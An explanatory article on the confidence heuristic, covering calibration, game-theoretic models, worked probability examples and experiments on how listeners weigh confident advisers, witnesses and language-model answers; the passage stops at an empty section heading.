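# The confidence heuristic and the persuasive power of certain-sounding speakers

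## What the confidence heuristic is and when it is reasonable

The confidence heuristic is the rule of thumb that a more confident speaker is more likely to be right. Like other heuristics, it saves effort but can lead to wrong conclusions. People use it when they cannot check a claim and have only the speaker's manner to judge by. Thomas and McFadyen (1995), in *The confidence heuristic*, named the rule and gave a mathematical rationale for it, and psychologists have since studied it in financial advice, eyewitness testimony and group decisions.

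Suppose a homeowner with a damp wall asks two plumbers whether a pipe is leaking behind it. One says it certainly is. The other says it probably isn't, but that it's hard to tell from outside. The homeowner knows nothing about plumbing, has never dealt with either plumber, and must decide today whether to open up the wall. Going with the plumber who sounds sure makes sense if plumbers who sound sure are right more often than those who don't. It also matters what each plumber stands to gain from the answer.

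### Confidence, accuracy and calibration

Expressed confidence is how sure a speaker sounds, whatever the speaker privately believes. Speakers convey it through words, numbers, voice and bearing, and they lower it with hedges such as "might" or "I am not sure", which weaken their commitment to a claim. They also convey it by when they speak. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, found that the better-informed member of a pair was usually the first to suggest an answer.

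Wesson (2005) points out in *The communication and influence of confidence and uncertainty* that numbers are the easiest form of expressed confidence to score, but most people prefer to express their own confidence in words. Listeners attach quite different percentages to the same phrase, but they agree on how phrases rank, with "I know" signaling more confidence than "I think".

Accuracy is the share of a speaker's claims that turn out right. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy, so a calibrated speaker's claims made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Judging calibration takes many claims, because a single claim is either right or wrong. Overconfidence is stated confidence that exceeds accuracy, and underconfidence is the reverse. The table gives invented records for four plumbers, each of whom made 100 yes-or-no calls about leaks, always at the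 same level of confidence.

| Plumber | Stated confidence | Calls that proved right, out of 100 | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 90% | 90 | Calibrated |
| Karl | 90% | 70 | Overconfident by 20 points |
| Mona | 60% | 60 | Calibrated |
| Theo | 60% | 75 | Underconfident by 15 points |

Mona is perfectly calibrated but the least accurate of the four. Karl is badly overconfident, yet a customer choosing between him and Mona still does better with Karl. A customer choosing between Karl and Theo would do worse with Karl. The heuristic therefore works when the surer speaker is the more accurate one, which can be true even if every speaker is overconfident.

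In a pilot study by Pulford and colleagues, 26 people judged which of two shapes was closer in size to a target shape. When one shape was clearly closer, people chose it 90.5% of the time, with an average confidence of 88%. When the target lay midway between the two, people could only guess, and their choices split about evenly. They still reported confidence of 72% to 76%, which made them overconfident by more than 20 points. But they were less confident than people who had good evidence and chose correctly, so a listener who followed the more confident of the two would have picked the right person. The few who had good evidence but chose the wrong shape were also less confident, at 67%.

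How much weight a speaker's confidence deserves depends on what they are confident about. Banerjee, Rocklage and colleagues (2026), in *Confident judgments of (mis)information veracity are more, rather than less, accurate*, asked 503 participants to judge whether news headlines were accurate. Confidence in a specific judgement predicted greater accuracy, while general confidence in one's abilities predicted lower accuracy. If this holds outside headlines, a homeowner should give some weight to a plumber who is unusually sure about a particular wall, and much less to one who is sure about everything. However, the homeowner can't tell the two apart at a first meeting.

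Listeners given a choice do not always favour the well-calibrated adviser. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004), students tended to prefer an overconfident financial adviser to a reasonably well calibrated one.

### Measuring the influence of advice

Much of the evidence on advice comes from the judge-adviser experiment. A participant in the role of judge answers a question, hears a recommendation from one or more advisers, and then gives a final answer, for which the judge alone is responsible. Wesson argues that this setup resembles everyday decisions more closely than a group that has to reach a consensus, and its results are easier to interpret. A confident group member may prevail by talking more or by refusing to budge, and those effects are hard to separate from the effect of sounding sure. With a scripted adviser, the experimenter can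 keep the advice fixed and change only how confident the adviser sounds.

When the answer is a number, researchers can express the adviser's influence as the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the judge's first estimate to the adviser's estimate that the judge moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a judge first estimates that two cities are 200 kilometres apart, an adviser confidently says 300, and the judge settles on 240. The weight of advice is (240 − 200) / (300 − 200), or 0.4. A judge who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it fully scores 1. If the adviser hedges the same figure and similar judges move only to 220, their weight of advice is 0.2. The effect of the adviser's confidence is the difference between the two weights, which is also 0.2.

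Weight of advice is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is then zero. It also does not suit yes-or-no questions, for which experimenters instead count how often judges choose the adviser's answer. Asking for a first estimate may anchor people to it, so Pulford and colleagues left that step out of their experiments. Most importantly, weight of advice measures influence but not merit, so a judge who moves 90% of the way towards the advice scores 0.9 however unreliable the adviser is.

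### Why deferring pays when interests are shared

Thomas and McFadyen used game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people choose, to ask when it would be rational for people to rely on each other's confidence. In their model, two players must each choose among the same options. One combination of choices is better for both players than any other, but neither knows for certain which one it is. Each has some private information about it, and one player's information is more reliable than the other's.

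The players can talk but cannot directly share their evidence, so they have to convey its strength through the way they argue. Thomas and McFadyen assumed that people express confidence in proportion to how sure they are, and that listeners find a confident statement more persuasive than a tentative one. They regarded expressing confidence in this way as a social norm. Pulford and colleagues add that it might equally be an automatic habit, and that the model would work just as well as long as most people had it.

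Pulford and colleagues illustrate the model with two friends, Ava and Ben, who are choosing between a Thai and an Italian restaurant. Ava has heard about both from her sister, who has eaten at each. Ben knows nothing about either. The friends' first preference is to eat together at the better restaurant, their second is to eat together at the worse one, and their last is to fail to agree and miss the meal.

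For example, suppose the better restaurant is worth 2 points to each friend, the worse one 1 point, and a missed meal nothing. Suppose also that Ben has some evidence of his own, and that Ava's evidence points to the better restaurant 80% of the time and Ben's 60% of the time, independently of each other. If both follow Ava's evidence, each can expect 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 points. If both follow Ben's, each can expect 1.6. If each follows their own evidence, they both pick the better place 48% of the time, both pick the worse place 8% of the time, and otherwise miss each other, so each can expect 1.04 points.

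Most of the gain here comes from agreeing on any choice. Agreeing on the better-informed friend's choice adds another 0.2 points, and confidence lets the pair work out which friend is better informed.

The same figures show that neither friend gains by bluffing, because their interests are shared. Suppose Ava has the 60% evidence but feigns certainty. Ben defers, they follow the weaker evidence, and Ava's expected score drops from 1.8 to 1.6 along with his. Understating confidence does the same damage, because it leads the better-informed friend to leave the decision to the other.

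Thomas and McFadyen proved that under these conditions the heuristic reliably leads the players to the best joint solution. *Confused about who to believe when information clashes*, a popular account in The Conversation, describes people as ending up "believing the right answers". This slightly overstates the result in cases like the one above, where the pair follows the best evidence available and still chooses the worse restaurant one time in five.

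The model is also limited to cases where evidence is hard to share. Pulford and colleagues note that when a question has a demonstrably correct answer, someone who knows it can win others over by argument without sounding especially sure. They expect confidence to matter most for judgements that people struggle to put into words, such as whether two faces look alike. If the hesitant plumber can point to a dry pipe through a gap in the skirting board, the homeowner should judge by the pipe rather than by how sure the plumber sounds.

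The other requirement is that the speaker and listener share interests, and many advisers do not meet it. Pulford and colleagues give the example of a used-car dealer who assures a customer that a car is good for at least five more years. The dealer probably knows more about the car than the customer, but profits from the sale whether or not the car lasts. The dealer therefore has reason to sound equally sure about good and bad cars, and the assurance doesn't help the customer tell them apart. The plumber who is certain about the leak may be in the same position if he or she would also get the repair job. Wesson raises a related doubt about applying the model to advice in general, since advisers need not share the interests of the people they advise. Bluffing may damage a speaker's reputation once people notice it, but that protects only listeners who can learn of the speaker's record.

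### What a listener can infer from a disagreement

The homeowner just wants to know whether the pipe leaks, not to coordinate with anyone. Because this is a yes-or-no question, a short calculation can show how much the difference in confidence should matter. Suppose that plumbers' confident claims are right 80% of the time and their tentative ones 60%, whichever answer is true. Suppose also that the homeowner initially considers both answers equally likely, and that the plumbers' errors are independent, so one plumber being wrong doesn't change the chance that the other is. Multiplying the probabilities gives four possible cases.

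| | Tentative adviser right | Tentative adviser wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confident adviser right | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 |
| Confident adviser wrong | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 |

With only two possible answers, the plumbers disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong, which happens with probability 0.32 + 0.12 = 0.44. The confident plumber is right in 0.32 of that 0.44, or about 73% of disagreements. The homeowner should lean towards the confident plumber, but less heavily than the 80% record alone would suggest, because the tentative plumber's dissent is also evidence. If the two had agreed, they would have been right with probability 0.48/0.56, or about 86%.

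If confident claims are right with probability p and tentative ones with probability q, then when a confident adviser and a tentative one disagree, the confident one is right with probability p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)]. This is above one half whenever p is greater than q.

When the two plumbers disagree, the confident one is more likely to be right even if their errors are not independent. The cases where only the confident one is right always outnumber the cases where only the tentative one is right by 0.8 − 0.6, or 20 in every 100. If the plumbers tend to make the same mistakes, they disagree less often, and the confident one is right in more than 73% of their disagreements.

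Independence matters much more when the listener compares the number of advisers on each side. Each independent tentative adviser who disagrees with the confident one lowers the confident adviser's chance of being right, to 64% against two, 54% against three and 44% against four, at which point the listener should switch sides. But if all four got their opinion from the same colleague, they count as one adviser, and the confident adviser's chance of being right goes back to 73%.

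The calculation should also include what the listener already believes. A homeowner who had good reason to think a leak only 20% likely should raise that to 40% after hearing this disagreement, which means the confident plumber is still probably wrong.

All of this takes the 80% and 60% as given, but a real listener has to guess them, and the guess should depend on the question. On a matter that nobody could know much about, great certainty may mean that the speaker has not understood the difficulty, so confident claims might be no more accurate than tentative ones, or even less accurate. Some listeners seem to reason this way. According to *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, people who score higher on a test of reflective thinking tend to see high confidence in a forecaster as a sign of incompetence, unless the situation itself looks highly certain.

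### How bluffing erodes the cue

If some of the plumbers bluff, confident claims may be right only 60% of the time, the same as tentative ones. Each adviser is then the only one right with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the confident adviser is right in exactly half of the disagreements, and the homeowner does no better by trusting that adviser than by tossing a coin.

How much bluffing this takes depends on what the bluffers know. Suppose they would honestly have been tentative, with evidence that is right 60% of the time. If they make half of all confident claims, the accuracy of confident claims falls to 70%, and the confident adviser is still right in 61% of disagreements. The advantage disappears only when every confident claim is a bluff.

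Lies reduce accuracy far more. A speaker whose evidence is right 80% of the time, but who confidently asserts the opposite of what it suggests, will be right 20% of the time. If a third of confident claims are lies of this kind, the overall accuracy of confident claims falls to 60%. If more than a third are, the tentative adviser is more likely to be right.

Some speakers may inflate their confidence without intending to deceive. In *Strategically delusional*, Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2025) consider the hypothesis that people become overconfident as a strategy for influencing others. A speaker who had come to overestimate their own knowledge would sound exactly as sure as they felt, and so would follow Thomas and McFadyen's norm. The listener would be no better off than with a bluffer, because the speaker's confidence would still exceed what the evidence supports.

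Pulford, Mangiarulo and Colman (2025), in *Confidence signalling aids deception in strategic interactions*, tested what people do when they can benefit from misleading a partner. Pairs of students judged which of two shapes was closer in size to a target. One partner had clear evidence and the other had useless evidence. Each player earned 30 if both chose the right shape and 20 if both chose the wrong one. If only one player was right, that player earned 60 and the other earned 10 or nothing. The better-informed player therefore did best by choosing correctly while the partner got it wrong.

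Even so, the better-informed players opened with the right answer on 63% of trials and with a false one on only 6%. On the other 31%, they waited for their partner to suggest something first. Pulford, Mangiarulo and Colman interpret this as a possible attempt by the players to seem less sure than they were, the opposite of the car dealer's bluff, and describe it as the most common and effective form of deception in the game.

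Holding back was certainly the most common strategy, but the evidence that it was effective is weaker. When players held back and then gave the right answer, their partners chose correctly 78% of the time, compared with 80% when players had been truthful from the start. When players held back and then gave a false answer, only 26% of partners chose correctly. The false answer seems to account for nearly all of that drop.

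The partners' suspicion also lowered payoffs. When the better-informed player was honest from the start, the partner still chose the wrong shape on a fifth of trials and received the lowest payoff. In an earlier experiment with the same kind of shapes, Pulford and colleagues paid both players for agreeing, and the two ended up with different answers on only 6% of trials.

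## Experiments on whether listeners follow confident speakers

Most experiments on the confidence heuristic measured only one or two of three outcomes, which are whether listeners like the confident speaker better, whether they accept that speaker's answer, and whether they end up with the right answer more often as a result. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a homeowner with a damp wall may like a confident plumber and still get a second opinion, or dislike the plumber and follow the advice anyway. Readers can therefore easily read too much into a report that people "prefer" or "trust" confident speakers.

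### Choosing an adviser

Price and Stone ran three experiments for *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One adviser gave moderate probabilities that matched the outcomes reasonably well, and the other gave more extreme ones. According to Wake Forest University's press release, *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), the advisers judged 24 stocks and were right about the same number. Two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident adviser.

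The students thought that the extreme adviser knew more. In the third experiment, the adviser's confidence also influenced how many correct calls they thought the adviser had made. Both beliefs were related to which adviser the students preferred, so their preference was not just a liking for a bold manner.

Whether such a preference is harmful depends on how the client uses the advice. Suppose both advisers expect certain stocks to rise, one at 70% and the other at 90%, and 70% of those stocks do rise. A client who only wants to know the direction of the price gets the same answer from both. But suppose the client can pay £80 for a bet that returns £100 if the stock rises. The bet loses £10 on average, but a client who believes the second adviser's 90% would expect to gain £10. The second adviser therefore costs that client money, even though both advisers are right about the direction equally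 often.

In Price and Stone's third experiment, students with a higher need for cognition, a measure of how much people engage in and enjoy thinking, leaned further towards the extreme adviser. So did students who scored higher on right-wing authoritarianism. The need-for-cognition result makes it hard to attribute the preference to mental laziness alone. It also fits poorly with *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, which found that reflective thinkers tend to be wary of high confidence. But the two scales measure different things, since people can enjoy thinking without stopping to question a first impression.

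### Taking the adviser's answer

Judge-adviser experiments measure what people do with advice, since people can hire an adviser and then ignore them. Sniezek and Van Swol published an influential one in 2001. *Trust is a two way street*, a later study of what makes advisers persuasive, reports that they found judges who trusted their advisers were more likely to take the advice and were more confident after using it.

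However, Sniezek and Van Swol let their advisers express whatever confidence they had, and the more confident advisers tended to be more accurate. Sah, Moore and MacCoun point out in *Cheap talk and credibility* (2013) that the advisers also earned a reward when the judge was correct, and that both sides knew it. These conditions are close to those under which deferring makes sense in Thomas and McFadyen's model. A judge who followed a confident adviser may have been using confidence as a good cue, or responding to some other sign that the adviser knew the answer.

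In their second study, Sah and colleagues scripted the advisers so that confidence carried no information about accuracy. Participants estimated the weights of five people from head-and-shoulders photographs, dividing 100% of probability among fourteen ten-pound bands. They then heard from an adviser who had supposedly seen full-body pictures, and could revise their estimates. More accurate participants had a better chance of winning a $100 prize. Confident advisers named a band and said they were 85% to 100% sure of it, while tentative advisers said they were 25% to 35% sure. Depending on the condition, advisers of either kind were right all five times or wrong all five times.

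Among the 131 participants who got no feedback, the average weight of advice was 0.93 with a confident adviser and 0.60 with a tentative one. At these averages, someone who had correctly guessed 150 pounds and then heard a confident adviser say 180 would change their guess to about 178. If the adviser were tentative, they would change it to 168. The reported statistics imply a difference of about half a standard deviation, conventionally considered a medium-sized effect. Participants gave almost the same weight to accurate advice (0.77) as to inaccurate advice (0.79).

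A weight of 0.60 is still high for an adviser who is only 30% sure. But a random guess would land in the right band one time in fourteen, or about 7%, so an adviser who claims 30% confidence is claiming to do better than chance.

Participants also rated their adviser on qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and reliability. Without feedback, confident advisers scored higher on average than tentative ones (3.54 against 3.20), again a difference of about half a standard deviation. Among another 126 participants, who could pay for feedback, confident advisers still had more influence, with a weight of advice of 0.77 against 0.54, but their ratings were not significantly higher.

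*The social influence of confidence in group decision making* (Zarnoth and Sniezek, 1997) examined confidence among people who had to reach a decision together. Sah and colleagues list it among the studies in which confidence increased persuasiveness, and among those that let confidence vary naturally. As with Sniezek and Van Swol's pairs, the most confident members may therefore have prevailed because they knew more, or because, as Wesson warned, confident people talk more and refuse to change their position. Superior knowledge less easily explains the results of a 1996 study by Bloomfield, Libby and Nelson, which, according to Pulford and colleagues, showed that the most confident member had a disproportionate influence on the group even when that member was wrong.

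### Becoming more accurate

Sah and colleagues made confidence uninformative in their experiment, so following it could not make participants more accurate on average. Pulford and colleagues tested a more favourable case. In three experiments with 216 students in total, they gave one member of each pair much better evidence than the other. The partners could talk but could not see each other's evidence, and each then chose an answer. In the first two experiments, both earned 40p if they agreed on the right answer, 20p if they agreed on a wrong one, and nothing if they disagreed.

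In the first experiment, each partner had a computer-generated likeness of a suspect, of the kind police make from witnesses' descriptions, and both looked at the same nine photographs of faces. One partner's likeness strongly resembled one of the photographs, and the other's resembled none of them. The later experiments used the shape-matching task, and in the third, some pairs talked face to face while others used instant messages.

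| Experiment | Participants | Task | Both chose the right answer | Both chose the same wrong answer | Chose differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | Nine faces | 61% | 32% | 7% |
| 2 | 82 | Two shapes | 86% | 8% | 6% |
| 3 | 78 | Two shapes, in person or by message | 85% | 10% | 6% |

Pulford and colleagues counted agreement on the right answer as persuasion by the better-informed partner, and agreement on a wrong one as persuasion by the other. By that count, the strength of the evidence accounted for 51% of the relevant variation in persuasion in the first experiment, 94% in the second and 88% in the third. These effects are very large for psychology, but they aren't comparable with the half a standard deviation in Sah and colleagues' study, because one partner's success is the other's failure, which widens the gap between them.

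Averaged over both partners, accuracy rose from about 40% when people worked alone to 63% in pairs. In a pilot study, people working alone with only the poor likenesses picked the right face 7% of the time. After talking to a better-informed partner, people with the same likenesses picked it 60% of the time. The better-informed partners' accuracy fell from 73% alone to 66% in pairs, because some of them gave way to a partner who knew less.

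Based on the pilot figures for the shapes, two people choosing separately would both be right about 48% of the time. In the second experiment, both partners chose correctly on 86% of trials. Nearly all of the improvement was in the choices of the partner with weak evidence, since people with strong evidence seldom chose wrongly even on their own.

Pulford and colleagues varied the evidence and let confidence change with it, so it is less clear how much of the gain came from confidence. Partners in the face experiment described ears, eyebrows and hairstyles at length, and a listener may have found the description convincing regardless of tone. Some listeners did respond to confidence, though. When a partner claimed to be 75% to 80% sure, one participant answered, "That's a lot higher than me, so let's go 7."

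The larger effect with shapes fits Pulford and colleagues' view that confidence matters most when reasons are hard to put into words. But the shape task also had two options instead of nine, and the better-informed partner was more often right, so comparing the tasks can't show whether the difficulty of explaining reasons caused the larger effect. The payments also encouraged a partner with no useful evidence to give way.

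In the third experiment, pairs who typed to each other did about as well as pairs who sat face to face, so listeners did not need signs of confidence such as a firm voice or a steady gaze. Their conversations were often only a few words long. Participants who more often suggested an answer first also persuaded their partners more often, with correlations of about 0.4 whether their evidence was strong or weak. Speaking first without suggesting an answer, often by asking a question such as "So which one do you think?", was not significantly related to persuasion.

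Deferring to the more confident person can also make people less accurate, even when everyone is sincere. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, describes research on pairs that used questions most people get wrong, such as whether Zurich or Bern has the larger population. Many people choose Bern because it is the capital, but Zurich is larger. On questions like these, the best strategy was to take the less confident partner's answer. People may feel sure because an answer comes easily to mind, and on a trick question the wrong answer comes most easily. Listeners who could recognize such questions would know when to reverse the rule, but they would probably also need less help answering them.

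### Status and competition

Anderson, Brion, Moore and Kennedy (2012) studied how confidence affects a speaker's standing with others. Sah and colleagues cite their work for the finding that confident people attain status more readily, and Gaertig and Simmons (2023) cite it as evidence that overconfident advice can benefit the person who gives it. Unlike winning a single argument, gaining status carries over to later discussions. If a committee comes to see its most confident member as its ablest, the others may consult that person first, even on matters where he or she claims no special certainty. Overconfidence could then benefit the speaker well after the claim that earned the status.

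Pulford and colleagues cite earlier research in which people with dominant personalities also had more influence in groups and were rated more competent. In their third experiment, dominant participants were more persuasive when their evidence was weak, but dominance made no significant difference when the evidence was strong. This result needs replication because the sample was small and the researchers tested many personality measures.

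Radzevick and Moore's *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (2011) describes experiments in which advisers tried to sell their advice. In one, several advisers competed for customers, and in another each adviser had a single customer. Advisers were overconfident in both, and their overconfidence helped them sell, but they were more overconfident when they competed. In a third study, competition increased overconfidence even when some advisers were better than others.

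Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise* reproduces a New Scientist report on Moore's research, in which customers bought advice to help them guess people's weights. Before buying, they could see how confident each adviser was but not which weights the adviser favoured. The more confident advisers found more buyers from the start, and advisers responded by giving increasingly precise answers as the game went on. This escalation disappeared when customers could only take or leave one adviser's advice.

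Rivals would produce this pattern if customers buy from whichever adviser claims more confidence. When two advisers have equally good evidence that justifies 60% confidence, the first can win all the customers by claiming 65%, the second can win them back with 70%, and so on until both claim near certainty. The customers then pay for confidence that doesn't indicate who knows more. A lone adviser has no rival to outdo but may still exaggerate to make a sale.

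In the later rounds, customers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong before, but their preference for confidence more than outweighed this caution. Marketplace's *It's not what you say…* (2009) therefore overstated this research when it summarised it as showing that people overwhelmingly choose a very confident adviser who is usually wrong over a less confident one who is usually right.

### Confident wording from language models

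Researchers can use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to change how sure an answer sounds without changing the answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o explain their answers to questions, starting each explanation with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The 179 participants in this experiment each read answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was correct.

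Each step up in confidence raised those estimates, for all three models and for both multiple-choice and short-answer questions. The data were more than 100 times as likely if the wording affected the estimates as if it did not. Steyvers and colleagues also balanced the wordings across questions, so confident answers were not concentrated on easier questions. This answers the objection that listeners only seem to follow confidence because confident speakers tend to know more.

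Longer explanations also raised the estimates, but did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Length may therefore work like expressed confidence, even in an answer that does not claim certainty.

In a separate experiment, 122 participants judged the models' ordinary explanations. Given a random pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, they would have rated the correct one higher about 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The probabilities the models assigned to the same answers would have been higher for the correct one 75% to 78% of the time. The wording of the explanations therefore conveyed very little of the models' useful information about which answers to trust.

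Steyvers and colleagues then tested whether matching the wording to the calculated probability would help. From their existing data, they selected the cases in which a confident explanation accompanied a high probability, a tentative one a low probability, and so on. In these cases, participants were better at judging which answers were correct, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate.

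This is probably because most participants knew little about the subjects. Someone who learns that answer A is doubtful still has to choose among B, C and D. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overrode it, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model was right on 39% of those questions. Well-matched wording would be more useful to someone who could look up doubtful answers.

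In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) asked people to choose between relying on a language model's reply and looking up the answer. They recruited 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese, and tested everyone in English as well. Participants saw hard geography questions with only the opening words of the reply, such as "I think it's...". When the opening was strongly worded, they relied on the reply 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese.

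English speakers relied less on hedged replies, as the confidence heuristic predicts. But they relied more on replies with plain openings such as "The answer is..." than on strongly worded ones, so a reply with no marks of confidence did not come across as neutral. Insisting on certainty may make listeners wonder whether there is any doubt, more than a plain statement would.

Japanese speakers were also more willing to rely on hedged replies in Japanese than in English. Hedging is more common in Japanese, so listeners may expect it and treat a phrase such as "I think" as a weaker sign of doubt.

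Rathi and colleagues then estimated how often people would rely on a confident but wrong reply. They multiplied the rate of reliance by the share of a model's strongly worded answers that were wrong on a large multiple-choice exam. For GPT-4o in English, this gives 66% × 11%, or about 7%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model they tested, the result in Japanese is 79% × 70%, or about 55%. These estimates are rough because the reliance rates come from geography questions and the error rates from an exam in many subjects. The calculation also assumes that people are as likely to rely on wrong answers as on right ones.

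For the two Llama models, strongly worded answers were no more accurate than hedged ones, so relying on the wording did not help users. GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were slightly more accurate. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier and are far weaker than current ones, so their error rates are out of date. People's responses to the words "I am sure" are less likely to have changed.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites several earlier works for the view that a confident tone increases trust even in wrong answers and that a hedged tone reduces it. But more confidence may not always increase trust. Xu, Song and Lee (2025), whom Rathi and colleagues cite, found that trust rose when a model expressed a medium level of uncertainty.

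Trust in the model also differs from confidence in one's own decision. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people made decisions with advice from an AI system and rated how sure they were of each decision on a seven-point scale. They were surer when the system's certainty was high, and this accounted for 12% of the relevant variation, but the averages differed by only 0.2 to 0.4 points. The difference was 0.2 even among people who received no explanation with the advice, so some of it may be because the questions were easier when the system was more certain.

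### Low stakes and missing feedback

Price and Stone's students chose between imaginary advisers, and participants' average earnings in Pulford and colleagues' three experiments never exceeded £7.44. People might examine advice more carefully when a mistake could lose them a house or a job, or fear might make them rely more on anyone who seems certain.

*Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) found that game show contestants were more likely to ask for advice when the stakes were higher. They gave the advice relatively high weight, whereas laboratory studies generally find that people give advice too little weight. The contestants' estimates hardly improved, and averaging their first estimates with the advice would not have helped much either. These findings concern advice in general, so they do not show whether a confident adviser's advantage grows or shrinks as the stakes rise.

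A more serious limitation is that many experiments gave participants no feedback. When Sah and colleagues automatically showed participants how accurate their adviser had been, accuracy determined how far they followed the advice, and confidence no longer made a significant difference.

Leong (2017) found that people overestimated advisers' accuracy despite repeated feedback, and bet on their predictions more than the advisers' performance warranted. Their choices fit a model in which people began with optimistic expectations and then gave more weight to evidence that confirmed those expectations. The bias disappeared when Leong gave participants well-calibrated expectations at the start.

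Outside the laboratory, getting feedback also tends to take time or money. In Sah and colleagues' paid condition, participants could earn up to two lottery tickets per photograph and could give up one to check their adviser's accuracy on that photograph. Feedback was bought at least once by 53% of participants with a tentative adviser and 35% of those with a confident one. Out of five possible checks, the first group made an average of 1.58 and the second 0.63.

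Among participants who never bought feedback, the weight of advice was 0.83 for confident advisers and 0.42 for tentative ones. Among those who bought it, the two weights were almost identical, at 0.67 and 0.68. Participants chose whether to buy feedback, so the buyers may have been more sceptical to begin with, and the feedback may not explain the whole difference. But the researchers assigned advisers at random, so the adviser's confidence itself made people less likely to buy feedback. Whether the adviser was right had no detectable effect on how often participants bought it.

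## What happens when a confident speaker is shown to be wrong

Psychologists have found conflicting evidence about how much sounding certain adds to the damage to a speaker's credibility when the speaker turns out to be wrong. In some experiments, listeners turned against the confident speaker and preferred someone who had been less sure. In others, the confident speaker kept much of the advantage gained by sounding sure.

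### Witnesses who make a mistake

In one experiment from *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), Tenney, MacCoun, Spellman and Hastie had 103 participants compare two fictional eyewitnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. One witness sounded confident and the other unsure, and participants at first found the confident one more credible. They then learned, as The Psychologist recounts, that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day. After that, participants found the unsure witness more credible.

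Both witnesses had made a mistake about something other than the accident. Participants seem to have judged each witness's confidence in light of that mistake. The unsure witness had warned that they might be wrong, but the confident witness had not, so the confident witness's certainty about the accident now counted for less too. The researchers compared a confident error to a clock that strikes thirteen, which makes people doubt the first twelve strokes as well. If participants had cared only about accuracy, they would have marked both witnesses down equally, and the confident one would have stayed ahead.

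MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney ran two more experiments in 2008, in which participants again chose between opposing witnesses to a car accident. They argue that listeners assume confidence is a good guide to accuracy until they learn how well calibrated a particular speaker is. Participants favoured well-calibrated witnesses, and neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained which witness they believed.

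The three researchers conclude that credibility depends on whether speakers were justified in believing what they said, so some errors are forgivable. Suppose the plumber was certain because a normally reliable moisture meter gave a high reading, but the meter turned out to be faulty. The homeowner could reasonably trust the plumber's next confident claim almost as much as before. A plumber who was just as certain after only glancing at the wallpaper deserves less trust, even if the pipe does leak.

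*Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier study in which participants at first preferred overconfident job applicants to more modest ones. Once participants learned that the overconfident applicants had exaggerated a crucial skill, they passed over those applicants, even though both groups were equally skilled.

### How much one error should cost

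A short calculation shows why a single confident error can do so much damage to a speaker's credibility. Suppose half of all plumbers are calibrated and are right in 95% of their confident claims. The other half are overclaimers, who sound just as sure but are right in only 60%. A homeowner who has just met a plumber can't tell which type the plumber is, so the chance of an overclaimer is 50%.

Out of 100 confident claims by each type, the calibrated plumbers get 5 wrong and the overclaimers get 40. Overclaimers therefore make 40 of the 45 errors, so one confident error raises the chance that the plumber is an overclaimer from 50% to about 89%.

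If a homeowner thinks a plumber is equally likely to be an overclaimer, whose confident claims are wrong 40% of the time, or a well-calibrated speaker, whose confident claims are wrong 5% of the time, one error multiplies the odds that the plumber is an overclaimer by 0.40/0.05, or 8. A correct confident claim multiplies them by 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63, so the plumber needs five correct claims to make up for one error. A good record offers some protection. After ten correct confident claims, a first error raises the chance that the plumber is an overclaimer to only about 7%.

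The homeowner wants to know whether the plumber's next claim will be right. Before the error, a confident claim from a new plumber had a 77.5% chance of being right, halfway between 95% and 60%. After the error, the chance that the next confident claim is right falls to about 64%. If the first claim had been correct, it would have risen to only 81%.

An error in a tentative claim need not change the chance that the speaker is an overclaimer. If both types make tentative claims equally often and get 40% of them wrong, each type accounts for half of these errors, and the chance stays at 50%. In practice, overclaimers probably make fewer tentative claims. If calibrated plumbers are tentative half the time and overclaimers only a tenth of the time, then out of 100 claims by each type, calibrated plumbers make 20 tentative errors and overclaimers make 4. A plumber who has made such an error is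 therefore an overclaimer with a probability of 4/24, or 17%. The drop from 50% is due entirely to the hedging, and the probability would also be 17% if the tentative claim had been right.

Suppose that two new plumbers have each been wrong once, one confidently and one tentatively, and that they disagree about a second wall. Assume again, for simplicity, that both types make tentative claims equally often. If both plumbers are confident this time, the one who made the tentative error is right in about 66% of such disagreements. If that plumber is tentative again and the other is confident, the confident one is still slightly more likely to be right, at 54%, even though tentative claims are right 60% of the time overall.

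On these figures, a listener who switches to a speaker who is still unsure is overcorrecting. But this depends on how often overclaimers are wrong. If only half of their confident claims are right, the tentative plumber is more likely to be right, so participants who switched to the unsure witness may just have thought overclaimers were unreliable.

They may also have overreacted. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani ran an experiment in which reporters wanted to seem well informed and evaluators checked their reports against what actually happened. Evaluators reacted more strongly to a report's accuracy than the theory predicted. They also struggled to learn the reporters' strategies, and a homeowner would have similar trouble working out the 95% and 60% assumed in this calculation.

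### Advisers whose results are visible

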